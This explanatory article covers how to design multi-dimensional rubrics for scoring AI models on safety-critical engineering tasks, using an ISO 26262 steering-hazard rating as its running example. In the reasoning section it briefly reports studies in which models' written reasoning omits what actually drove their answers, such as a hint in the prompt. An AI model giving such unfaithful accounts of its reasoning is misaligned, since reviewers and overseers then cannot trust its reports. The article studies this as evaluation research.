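# Multi-dimensional rubrics for scoring AI models on safety-critical engineering tasks: criteria, weights and validity

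## What a scoring rubric is and what it is asked to judge here

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria for marking a piece of work, with descriptions of strong and weak performance on each criterion and a rule for combining the marks. Teachers use rubrics for essays and laboratory reports. Since about 2023, researchers have also used them to mark the output of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A multi-dimensional rubric gives separate marks for several qualities of the same answer, usually its accuracy, reasoning, handling of complex cases and structure. Engineers now apply such rubrics to work in which a mistake can hurt people, such as the safety rating of a car's steering. How much to trust the marks depends on the designers' choices, from the wording of each criterion to the calculation of the total.

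Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement, where they turned a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that another teacher could apply with the same result. In their account, evaluators of early language models relied largely on overall verdicts and single-number preference scores. Models were then given open-ended tasks with no answer key, and some, such as GPT-4, became capable enough to apply written criteria to other models' answers. A language model in that role is called a model judge. In G-Eval (2023), a model judge marks text on several qualities separately. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) broke physicians' expectations of a good medical answer into yes-or-no statements. Developers now also train models against rubric marks, so a flaw in a rubric can affect a model's behaviour as well as its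 score. Some of the test material still comes from classrooms. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked their scoring software against human graders' marks for college students' chemistry answers.

### Safety-critical tasks

An engineering task is safety-critical when an error in its result can contribute to death or injury. This depends little on how difficult the task is. For example, reading back a runway number is easy, but a wrong number can put two aircraft on the same runway.

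Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, distinguish this sense of safety from the one common in discussions of AI, where the word often means how well a model keeps to its guardrails and resists attempts to break them. They ask whether people can trust a model to do a particular task safely in a particular setting, and what evidence would justify that trust. Their examples include sorting patients for care after surgery based on referral letters, and updating the access schedule for work crews at a nuclear site.

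Researchers already score language models on several kinds of safety-critical work. One is hazard analysis, in which engineers systematically identify the ways a system could cause harm and rate each one. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from industrial car projects. Another is structural and electrical design. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of work a licensed engineer must sign off, such as sizing a steel roof deck or a building's cables.

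In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can identify the aircraft, action and values in an air traffic controller's instruction, and whether it can recognise a dangerous mistake when a pilot repeats the instruction back. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), the model has to write the controller's reply.

The nuclear material consists mostly of questions. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,239 of them: 750 yes-or-no, 206 that call for a number and 283 that call for a few words. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses the test that US reactor operators must pass, which ranges from reactor physics to emergency procedures. A wrong answer about isotopes endangers nobody directly, unlike a wrong altitude, which can endanger an aircraft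 within minutes if nobody catches it. Such questions measure knowledge that safe work requires, and a good score is weaker evidence about the work itself.

### A hazard to rate

For example, a language model might receive a description of a car's electric power steering and have to rate the hazard "unintended steering torque on a motorway" under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, describes such a system, in which a motor adds torque to the driver's effort while a steering column still connects the steering wheel mechanically to the road wheels. If a sensor fault causes the control unit to register the driver's torque in the wrong direction, the motor can push the car sideways against the driver's intention.

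The standard calls for three judgements:

- Severity (S) is the extent of the harm to people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure (E) is the probability that the car is in a driving situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). The probability of the fault itself plays no part.
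- Controllability (C) is the ability of the driver or other people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). A higher number means less control, which is easy to get backwards.

A lookup table then converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A stands QM, for quality management, which means that the hazard does not reach even the lowest ASIL. For the highest severity class, S3, the table reads:

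| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

The full table, which also has blocks for S1 and S2, follows the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

For the steering hazard, the reference answer (the expert-made solution against which a scorer marks a response) is S3, E4, C3. S3 applies because a car that swerves at motorway speed can hit another vehicle or a barrier with fatal force. E4 applies because driving at such speeds in traffic takes up more than a tenth of average driving time. C3 applies because the car covers 33 metres in one second at 120 km/h, so a driver who needs a second to react may already have left the lane. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives the hazard ASIL D.

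C2 is a defensible rating because the steering column is intact, a driver with both hands on the wheel might hold it against the motor, and some versions of the fault leave the driver some control of the steering. Combined with S3 and E4, it gives a sum of 9, which is ASIL C. Under the standard, however, analysts rate a hazard across many driving situations and keep the most severe rating. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International, presents a method and example results for vehicle motion control systems, including steering. This leaves less room for disagreement, but the choice of class is still a matter of judgement. Choosing C3 instead of C2 has large effects because it changes the ASIL, which sets how strict the later safety work on the steering must be.

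### The parts of a rubric

The complete marking sheet for a response to this task is a rubric. Its parts have fixed names, and the examples below are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the steering task |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | A broad quality with a mark of its own | Accuracy |
| Criterion | One checkable statement or scale within a dimension | "The response rates controllability as C3" |
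| Level | A step on a graded scale | 3 out of 5 for reasoning |
| Anchor | The text or example that fixes what earns a level | For a 3: "gives a reason for every class but ignores the driver's reaction time" |
| Weight | The number that fixes how much a criterion counts in the total | 10 for the controllability class, 1 for a tidy layout |
| Gate | A pass-or-fail condition that no other mark can make up for | A response that rates the hazard QM fails, whatever its other merits |

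Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish binary criteria, which a response either meets or does not, from ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels, and nominal criteria, which have unordered categories, such as the type of crash a response describes. They also allow negative weights, which subtract marks for a stated fault. A designer might use one to penalize invented test results. Even a heavily weighted criterion is not a pass/fail requirement, because enough small marks elsewhere can offset it.

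The rubric in the table is analytic, which means it gives separate marks, whereas a holistic rubric gives one overall mark. Suppose one response to the steering task argues clearly and at length for C2 and concludes with ASIL C, while another gives S3, E4, C3 and ASIL D without explanation. A scorer using a holistic rubric might give both 3 out of 5. With an analytic rubric, the first might earn 2 for accuracy and 4 for reasoning, and the second 5 and 1. Both pairs average 3, but the engineer who receives the responses has to correct a rating in the first and ask for a justification of the second.

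Besides this diagnostic use, Rao and Callison-Burch see two advantages in separate marks. They reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others, and they let us check how consistently scorers apply each criterion. But separate marks also require more design decisions, any of which can go wrong. Chen and colleagues add a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, which reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. In practice, rubrics often mix types. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* includes a holistic mark in an analytic rubric. Six of its seven scales, each from 1 to 5, score particular qualities such as phraseology, callsign use and safety, and the seventh scores overall quality.

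### Why matching against a key fails

Comparing each response with an answer key takes far less work than applying a rubric. Exact matching gives a point when the two agree, and it works well for some material. Yuchi and colleagues can automatically mark a true-or-false question about whether alpha and beta decay both produce continuous energy spectra. With a small tolerance, they can also automatically mark a calculation of the mass of natural uranium needed to make a given amount of fuel. They use a model judge for the short verbal answers because a synonym would fail an exact match.

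Exact matching is a poor fit for the ASIL in the steering task, even though the answer is a single letter. It would give zero to both ASIL C and QM, although ASIL C calls for nearly the full safety effort and QM for none of the special measures that an ASIL brings. The letter also doesn't show where an error arose. If the reference is S3, E4, C3, a response can reach ASIL C by understating any one of the three classes. Even a correct D can rest on bad reasoning. A model that chooses C3 "because the crash would be fatal" has confused controllability with severity, and the same confusion will produce a wrong rating in a situation where the driver has plenty of room to brake.

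Most engineering output is longer than a multiple-choice letter, so several answers can be right. Wu and colleagues found surface matching unreliable for hazard descriptions for this reason. The instructions to the model judge in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* describe the reference reply as one correct example, which a response need not match word for word.

Text-similarity measures are meant to give credit to answers that do not match the reference exactly. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts. Clegg and colleagues object that neither measures meaning as people understand it. Plain word overlap, the simplest measure of this kind, illustrates the problem. If the reference is "S3, E4, C3, therefore ASIL D", the wrong answer "S3,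 E4, C2, therefore ASIL C" shares four of its six terms. The correct answer "people could die, motorway driving is common, drivers could barely correct the swerve, so the highest integrity level applies" shares none. Cosine similarity handles paraphrase better, but it may not change much when C3 becomes C2. Clegg and colleagues also cite a study of question answering in nuclear medicine, in which string-based scores did not correlate with radiologists' assessments. A score from a language model came closer to the radiologists' rankings, though the correlation was still modest.

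Omissions are even harder to catch. Clegg and colleagues describe patients who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. The high oxygen levels routinely used under general anaesthesia can cause severe lung damage in these patients, even years later. If a pre-operative risk summary matched the reference sentence for sentence but left out the line on bleomycin, its similarity score would remain high, and the patient could die. According to Clegg and colleagues, the only way to find omissions at present is to compare the output with the source material by hand. A rubric can catch an omission only if its designer listed the missing item in advance as something the response must contain.

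Finally, errors of the same type differ in severity. Clegg and colleagues ask whether leaving a basic event out of a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, is worse than using the wrong logic at one of its junctions. The answer depends on where the error is in the tree. Chang and colleagues give a simpler example, in which one model output directs a pilot to contact "Singapore tower" instead of "Singapore ground" and another has an aircraft descend to flight level 250 instead of 240, a difference of about 1,000 feet. Each output has one wrong item, so a measure that counts all items equally gives both errors the same weight.

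Chang and colleagues compared two scores with air traffic controllers' ratings of how acceptable 200 model outputs were. The standard F1 score, which balances missed items against false ones, had a correlation of 0.44 with the ratings, while a score that penalises errors by their consequences had a correlation of 0.68. Squaring these figures shows that the standard score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in the ratings and the consequence-based score for about 46 per cent, which still leaves more than half unexplained. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) likewise reports that the usual aggregate scores made models look more dependable than they were. The models often identified the type of action correctly but failed on runway identifiers and limits on movement.

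Automatic checks can be used alongside a rubric. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) pairs automatic checks, such as measuring the similarity between responses, with expert ratings of completeness, truthfulness and accuracy. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) applies automatic checks first, then uses a rubric for what they cannot determine, such as whether a response states its assumptions, includes suitable verification steps and respects the problem's constraints.

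### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of the marks. If two engineers independently mark the same response to the steering task and one gives it 5 while the other gives it 2, the mark depends heavily on who gave it. Validity is how strongly the evidence supports a particular use of a score. Two scorers who both reward long answers can agree perfectly, but their marks would still be a poor reason to let a model rate steering hazards without supervision.

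## Choosing the criteria: accuracy, reasoning, complex cases and structure

The choice of criteria starts with the decision the score will inform, because the same score can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another. A car manufacturer might want to know which of two models writes the better first draft of a hazard analysis, whether its safety engineers can work from those drafts, or whether an update has made the model worse. In their framework for nuclear power, Boring and colleagues class comparisons with competitors or earlier versions as benchmarking. They class testing whether a system works for its users on their actual tasks as validation, which needs different evidence. They also warn that no amount of evaluation can make up for a poorly understood workflow, so evaluators should map the human task before writing any criteria.

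For the steering task, suppose the decision is whether a model may draft hazard ratings for a certified engineer to review. The designer then lists the ways a draft could lead to harm. A rating that is too low would weaken all the later safety work on the steering. A driving situation that the draft leaves out might never get a rating. If the draft assumes a safeguard the car does not have, such as a torque limiter, the hazard would look milder than it is. A rating that is too high does less damage, though it takes engineers' time away from other hazards.

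Each criterion should have a source other than the designer's taste. This can be a clause in a standard, a physical limit or a failure that someone has observed. Four criteria for the steering task might look like this:

| How the draft could lead to harm | Criterion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It understates how hard the car is to control | "The response rates controllability as C3" | The controllability classes in Part 3 of ISO 26262 |
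| It relies on a safeguard that may fail | "The ratings take no credit for safety mechanisms inside the steering system" | The rule in Part 3 that analysts rate a system without its internal safety mechanisms |
| It overestimates the time the driver has | "The response compares the driver's reaction time with the distance the car covers" | Physics: 33 metres in one second at 120 km/h |
| It drops a condition that makes the hazard worse | "The response mentions the wet road described in the task" | A known failure: models often leave out road and traffic conditions |

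"The response has a professional tone" has no such source, so it should go.

*Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics automatically, has a useful filter for turning known failures into criteria. A model receives a flawed response and a list of suspected faults. It turns a fault into a criterion only if the fault concerns something specific, such as a value, a threshold, a caveat or a safety issue, and the existing criteria would not penalize it. It skips vague and purely stylistic complaints. The new criterion must also catch other weak responses with the same underlying problem. By this standard, "does not justify C3 by saying that the crash would be fatal" is too narrow. "Justifies the controllability class by the driver's ability to avoid the harm" would catch many versions of the same mistake.

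The last step is to split compound criteria and remove overlaps. The guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which deals with rubrics for training models, require each item to test exactly one thing. "Rates severity as S3 and controllability as C3" breaks this rule, because a response with one class right and one wrong can't be marked properly. The same guidelines suggest that a model should fail about half of the items. That makes sense in training, where a criterion that every response meets doesn't help separate good responses from bad ones, but it is poor advice for a safety decision. Even if a model states the units of a torque 99 times out of 100, the rubric should keep that criterion to catch the one omission.

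### Accuracy, including what is missing

Accuracy means that the facts, values and classifications in a response are right. In the steering task, these are the three classes and the ASIL. A scorer checks them against the reference answer or the source documents, and calculated numbers need a tolerance. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering calculations, accepts a final value within 0.2 per cent of the correct one, with some further allowance for rounding.

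If a scorer checks only what a response contains, a short, cautious response can get full marks for accuracy even if it omits the most dangerous hazard. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who examined a model's answers about research papers found that subtle omissions could do as much harm as large ones, because the answer still looked sufficient.

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured omissions in a form of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst first lists a system's sensors, controllers and actuators, then combines them with the unsafe actions each could take. If the list omits a sensor, the analysis also omits all of that sensor's unsafe actions. Chen and Fleming asked four models, including GPT-4o, to list the components of systems described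 in patents. One query recovered 65.6 per cent of the components on average, and merging the answers to four differently worded queries recovered 92.1 per cent. If every component had had the same, independent chance of turning up in each query, four queries would have found 98.6 per cent. The shortfall suggests that some components are hard to find however the question is worded. These models are old, and newer ones may miss less, but the experiment also supports a practical method for rubric designers, which is to compile the list of required items using several people or several passes.

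Model judges are poor at noticing omissions without a list of facts to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Chance would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Changing the wording of the instructions or taking votes made little difference. Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking each one against the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent.

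Fox and colleagues attribute the result to the judge having no text to point at, and a missing hazard leaves no text either. A rubric takes its list of required facts from the reference answer, but a criterion such as "The response is complete" leaves the judge with the same open question that the eight designs failed to answer.

### Reasoning

Marks for reasoning depend on whether the steps in a response support its conclusion, whether it states its assumptions and whether it applies the right principles. Calculations allow an unusually strict check. Each of the 150 problem templates in EngTrace is a short program, certified by three experts, that generates a problem and computes its answer and every intermediate quantity. Gull and colleagues call these intermediate quantities milestones. Their software looks for each milestone in the response and recalculates the arithmetic shown there.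 A model judge assesses the milestones that the software cannot match.

This check can distinguish between models with similar final-answer scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.988 for final answers and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.987, but the software flagged faulty arithmetic in 0.6 per cent of DeepSeek's correct responses and 14.3 per cent of Claude's, partly because Claude shows more calculations that can be checked. Experts examined 189 flags from across the models and confirmed that 171 were real slips. The check also gives partial credit for wrong answers, which receive none under an answer-only score. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46 to 59 per cent of the milestones.

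Errors of principle are much harder to detect. Gull and colleagues planted 60 wrongly stated rules in responses whose final answers were correct. None of their automatic checks flagged any of the planted rules, and four model judges recognised at most about a third as errors. Such errors are more worrying in a hazard analysis. A response that chooses C3 because the crash would be fatal reaches the right class by the wrong rule, and at present an expert has to read it to find the error.

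Scoring by milestones also favours answers that follow the reference solution. In EngTrace, a valid derivation that bypasses a milestone gets no credit for that milestone. Hazard analysis has more acceptable routes than a textbook calculation, so its criteria should name what an analyst has to consider, such as the driver's reaction time, without requiring a set order.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines such reasoning as faithful when the information in the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. Reasoning is unfaithful, for example, when a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer but the steps never mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models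 acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. If the steering task came with a note that a previous analyst had chosen C2, a model might choose C2 because of the note, then justify it by the driver's grip on the wheel without mentioning the note.

Reading the steps more carefully does not solve this. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's solution to a mathematics problem mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model suspected a mistake read almost alike, but one had no effect on the probability of the final answer and the other raised it from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Model judges who saw only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline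 did, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. The experiments used small models on mathematics, so the gap may be a different size for larger models or for engineering.

A mark for reasoning therefore assesses the written argument. The argument is worth marking because the reviewing engineer has to check it and may have to defend it to an assessor, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will rate the next hazard. To test that, it helps to change the case and check whether the ratings change accordingly. If the same steering fault occurs at 10 km/h in an empty car park, a model whose earlier argument rested on speed and reaction time should lower its controllability class. If it still assigns C3, the argument probably had little influence on the rating.

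### Complex cases

The criterion for complex cases depends on the test items at least as much as on the marking, because graders cannot assess how a model handles contradictory documents if every task comes with a single, consistent description.

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* has three tiers of difficulty, with a checklist for each. At the undergraduate tier, a calculation should have correct steps, units and result. At the graduate tier, the response should also justify its method, state its assumptions and at least mention uncertainty. The professional tier adds realistic constraints, such as safety factors and inputs that may be unavailable, and the response should justify its conservative choices. For a professional troubleshooting task, the checklist includes the conditions under which work should stop.

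These tiers are a good source of criteria, but the published results provide little evidence about complex cases in practice. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 lost only 0.06 points between undergraduate and graduate items, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 0.30 to 0.32. Scores were highest on the undergraduate tier and lowest on the graduate tier, with the professional tier in between, so the labels seem to track academic sophistication more than the difficulty of engineering practice. The judges also gave each response one overall mark, so the results don't show which checklist items the models failed. According to the benchmark's documentation, its prompts may over-represent "clean" problem statements, and deliberately underspecified prompts are left to a later version.

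Designers who need complex cases will usually have to build them. A steering case might include conflicting documents, such as a specification that limits the motor to a torque the driver can overpower and a test report that records twice that torque. A good response reports the conflict and explains that the controllability class depends on which figure is correct. Another case might leave out whether a column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. The response should ask, or make the cautious assumption and state it. A third case might involve an unusual operating state, such as a car towing a caravan over an icy bridge. The driver has less control than usual there, but the situation is also rare, so the response should reconsider controllability and also lower the exposure class from the E4 used in the motorway case.

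Every such case needs a matching version without the conflict, as in the clinical notes of Fox and colleagues. Otherwise a model that reports a conflict in every set of documents gets full marks. Running several versions of each case also shows how consistently a model solves it. Gull and colleagues generated 15 versions of each problem template. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.969 for its final answers but solved all 15 versions for only 72 per cent of the templates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.988, less than two percentage points higher, and solved all 15 for 90 per cent.

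A rubric should score complex cases separately from routine ones. If 95 of 100 test items are routine, a model can fail every complex case and still score 95 per cent.

### Structure

Structure covers whether the output has the parts and format its next user needs. A program that transfers hazard ratings into a requirements database may miss a correct ASIL if it appears in the middle of a paragraph. Software can check most of this by testing whether each field exists and holds a permitted value.

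For longer jobs, the check can also cover the intermediate steps. *StructureClaw* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out structural engineering work with several programs. Its log records whether each action took place, whether the expected file appeared and whether it passed the checks at that stage. An engineer can then see that an agent built a structural model but never obtained an analysis result, which the final text alone might not reveal. The log does not prove that the engineering is correct, so *StructureClaw* also compares the agent's structural model and numerical results with references.

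Empty responses can distort an accuracy score. In EngTrace, the model GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses because it reached the limit on output length. Gull and colleagues counted these as zeros, which put GLM-5.3 seventh of eleven models. It would have ranked first if they had counted only the responses that stated an answer. The zeros are fair because an empty response is useless to an engineer, but a longer output limit might prevent empty responses and would not fix calculation errors. Recording missing output separately distinguishes it from those errors.

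The main risk with this dimension is that it rewards polish. In *Before Detection*, Eggleston and Rabb (2026) gave language models 21 exam questions in control engineering, with a rubric for accuracy, transparency of reasoning and level of thinking. One question asked for a circuit in a form where each component is written as an expression in a variable, *s*. Eggleston and Rabb report that the models put *s* in the numerator of the capacitor's term instead of the denominator, and that the responses still merited about 4 out of 5 because of their strong procedural structure. With that error, the capacitor would behave like an inductor, opposing the fast signals it should let through. The two model solutions printed in the paper give the term correctly, so the example is better evidence of how generous the marking was than of what the models did wrong.

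A designer can guard against this by naming the person or program that would be worse off without the feature. The criterion "The ASIL has its own field" passes this test because the database reads that field, while "The response uses headings and bold type" usually fails it.

### Ratings from real hazard analyses

SAFARI applies several of these ideas to engineers' safety analyses of real cars. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 cases that certified functional-safety engineers had analysed in workshops for industrial projects, then removed details that could identify the vehicles, projects or suppliers. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force or torque. A model therefore cannot score well just by recognising the malfunction and has to work out how the driving situation affects the risk.

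Each case has eleven input fields. Two specify the malfunction and the resulting hazard, and the other nine describe the situation: the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, type of road user, driver occupancy, the speeds of the car and the other road user, and their relative position. The first task is to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. The second is to give the exposure, severity and controllability classes, the resulting ASIL, a safety goal and the fault-tolerant time interval (the time between a fault and the harm it could cause).

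Two engineers reviewed every case independently and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest, and a final check confirmed that each ASIL matched its three classes. The 90 per cent is not corrected for chance agreement, which can be high when one label, here QM, is much more common than the others. It also covers texts and ratings together, so we cannot tell how often the reviewers agreed on controllability, where the models had the most trouble.

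Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases. They scored the classes and the ASIL by accuracy and by macro-F1, which averages the results for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A model that always answered QM could have respectable accuracy but would have a poor macro-F1. For the descriptions and safety goals, a model judge compared each response with the experts' text and marked four qualities from 1 to 5: the logic of the hazardous event, the physical consequences, the coverage of people at risk and the fit of the safety goal. Wu and colleagues converted these marks to a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, the rank correlation between the judge's marks and those of certified engineers ranged from 0.81 for hazard logic to 0.95 for safety goals. Marks from a second judge, built by another developer, matched the engineers' marks about equally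 well.

The ratings were poor. Each model ran twice with the same three worked examples, once with an added instruction to write out its reasoning, for a total of 18 runs. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison, such as assigning S3 whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist.

| Rating | Best macro-F1 from a model | Macro-F1 from the simple rules | Runs that the rules beat |
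|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

Writing out the reasoning made severity and controllability ratings worse in all nine models, although it improved estimates of the time interval in eight. It also made the models more likely to underrate hazards, which is the dangerous kind of error. They rated 14.9 per cent of the hazards that deserved an ASIL as QM without written reasoning, and 41.0 per cent with it. A reviewer who took a written argument as a sign of a careful rating would have been misled.

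Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards much better than they rate them. The average marks support this, but the models scored poorly on one part of the description, the logic of the hazardous event. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.598 on the descriptions, from 0.971 for the people at risk, 0.626 for physical consequences and 0.197 for hazard logic. No model scored above 0.200 for hazard logic. The judge may be too strict. A high correlation with the engineers' marks does not rule this out, because it shows only that the judge ranks responses much as they do. A judge that always gave one point less than the engineers would correlate perfectly with them.

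Omissions are part of the explanation. In one published example, a car on an urban road accelerates unexpectedly behind a slower vehicle. The experts' description mentions a downhill road and a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. It is fair to expect the distance, because it affects whether the driver can brake in time. It is less clear that the model should have mentioned the slope, since the published summary of the scenario does not include one. A model should lose marks for an omission only if it had the information or should have asked for it.

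SAFARI is a limited guide to other hazards. It covers only one malfunction, and its highest rating is ASIL C, so it contains nothing as critical as the steering hazard.

### Whether one error should count twice

In another published example from SAFARI, a car is slowing from 40 km/h as a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts chose E4, S3 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model's answer had C3 instead of C1, which gives ASIL D, apparently because it was based on how bad a collision would be and left out the room to brake. This mistake lowers SAFARI's results for both controllability and the ASIL. That is harmless when the two results are reported separately, but a rubric that added them would penalize the mistake twice, and a criterion for reasoning might penalize it a third time.

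Most guidance on writing rubrics forbids overlapping criteria. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has its experts put each fact in exactly one criterion, because repetition inflates the penalty for a single error. *Chasing the Tail* has the same rule. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead has a model write criteria from the standpoint of several roles, and the software deletes only exact duplicates. It keeps near-duplicates because a requirement that comes up independently under several roles is probably important, and because a model told to merge similar criteria could introduce its own bias.

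Agreement of that kind is useful evidence, but it should be reflected in the weight. Readers can see a weight of 10 for controllability in the rubric and dispute it. Three overlapping criteria have a similar effect on the total without anyone having chosen it.

A response should lose marks under accuracy for a wrong controllability class, but under reasoning only if it also contains a separate fault there. To test whether two criteria are separate, the designer can look for one plausible response that meets only the first and another that meets only the second. "Rates controllability as C3" and "shows that the driver cannot control the car" fail this test, because a response that argues for C2 will fail both. "Gives a reason for the controllability class that concerns the driver's ability to avoid the harm" is separate from the C3 criterion, because a response can give such a reason and still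 choose the wrong class, or choose the right class without giving one.

The ASIL criterion needs similar treatment. If it is "gives ASIL D", every response with the wrong controllability class loses that mark too. The criterion "gives the ASIL that follows from its own three classes" tests whether the response used the lookup table correctly. School examiners do the same when they give credit for later steps that follow correctly from an early error.

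Three responses to the steering task show the effect. All three correctly give S3 and E4. Both versions of the rubric have five criteria worth one mark each and differ only in their wording for the ASIL and the reasoning.

| Response | Marks with overlapping criteria | Marks with separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| C2 and ASIL C, with an argument about the driver's grip and reaction time | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
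| C2 and ASIL C, "because airbags protect the occupants" | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| C3 and ASIL D, "because the crash would be fatal" | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Overlapping criteria give an arguable judgement about the driver the same mark as a confusion between controllability and severity. If the criteria are separate, a response loses one mark for the confusion, whether or not its controllability class is right. Four out of five is still generous for a response that sets the safety requirements too low. Giving the controllability class more weight, or adding a gate for ratings below the reference, would correct this.

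## Writing the levels so that two scorers read them alike

A criterion tells a scorer what to look for, but two scorers can still disagree about how much of it a response needs for a given score. If one engineer gives an argument a 3 and another gives it a 2, it is often because nobody wrote down the difference between those scores. A designer can avoid the problem by using a yes-or-no check, or solve it by describing each level.

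### Yes-or-no checks and graded scales

A binary check leaves little to interpret, and a failed check identifies a specific fault, but it can't show how far off a response was. Under the check "rates controllability as C3", a response that chooses C2 and one that chooses C0 both fail, although C2 is arguable for the steering hazard and C0 is clearly wrong. A graded scale can separate these two responses, but scorers then have to choose between neighbouring levels and may disagree at each boundary.

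*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses expert-written criteria to mark the reports of AI research agents, compared binary marks with a three-level scale that allows partial credit. Agreement between people and model judges, measured by macro-F1, was about 0.72 to 0.76 with binary marks and 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. Some of this drop is expected, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common outcomes but only 0.33 with three. After adjusting for chance, the judges covered about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement with two levels and about a third with three, so the middle level still made agreement harder.

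Many engineering benchmarks need both right-or-wrong marking and graded scales. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks calculations as correct or incorrect, with a tolerance of 2 per cent for complex ones. For open-ended design problems, it gives up to ten points for each of four abilities, such as handling uncertainty, because two workable designs can differ greatly in quality.

### When partial credit is justified

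Partial credit makes sense when a partly correct response is useful to the person who receives it. An engineer who reviews a draft hazard analysis can keep the correct severity and exposure classes even if the controllability class is wrong. If the ratings went into a requirements database without review, one wrong class could make the whole set unsafe to use, and credit for the other two would make the response look better than it is.

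Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, makes the case for strict marking. The benchmark has 223 tasks from professional work, such as contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy, and many of them invite a plausible but wrong reading of the situation. Each rubric has three tiers of five binary criteria: mandatory, good-to-have and ideal. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is

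0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met).

For example, a response that meets all the mandatory criteria, three good-to-have criteria and one ideal criterion scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.66.

In one task, a model has to write a performance plan for a software engineer who once sued a previous employer. If even one goal depends on colleagues' opinions, the engineer can argue in court that the process was biased, however good the rest of the plan is. Models that scored zero on a task still met about half of the non-mandatory criteria, so an ordinary average would have given them respectable marks even though they had solved the wrong problem.

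With mandatory criteria, a single marking mistake can reduce a good response's score to zero. Suppose a scorer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a good response on each mandatory criterion, and these mistakes are independent. With five mandatory criteria, about 23 per cent of good responses would score zero. Mandatory criteria therefore need the clearest wording in the rubric.

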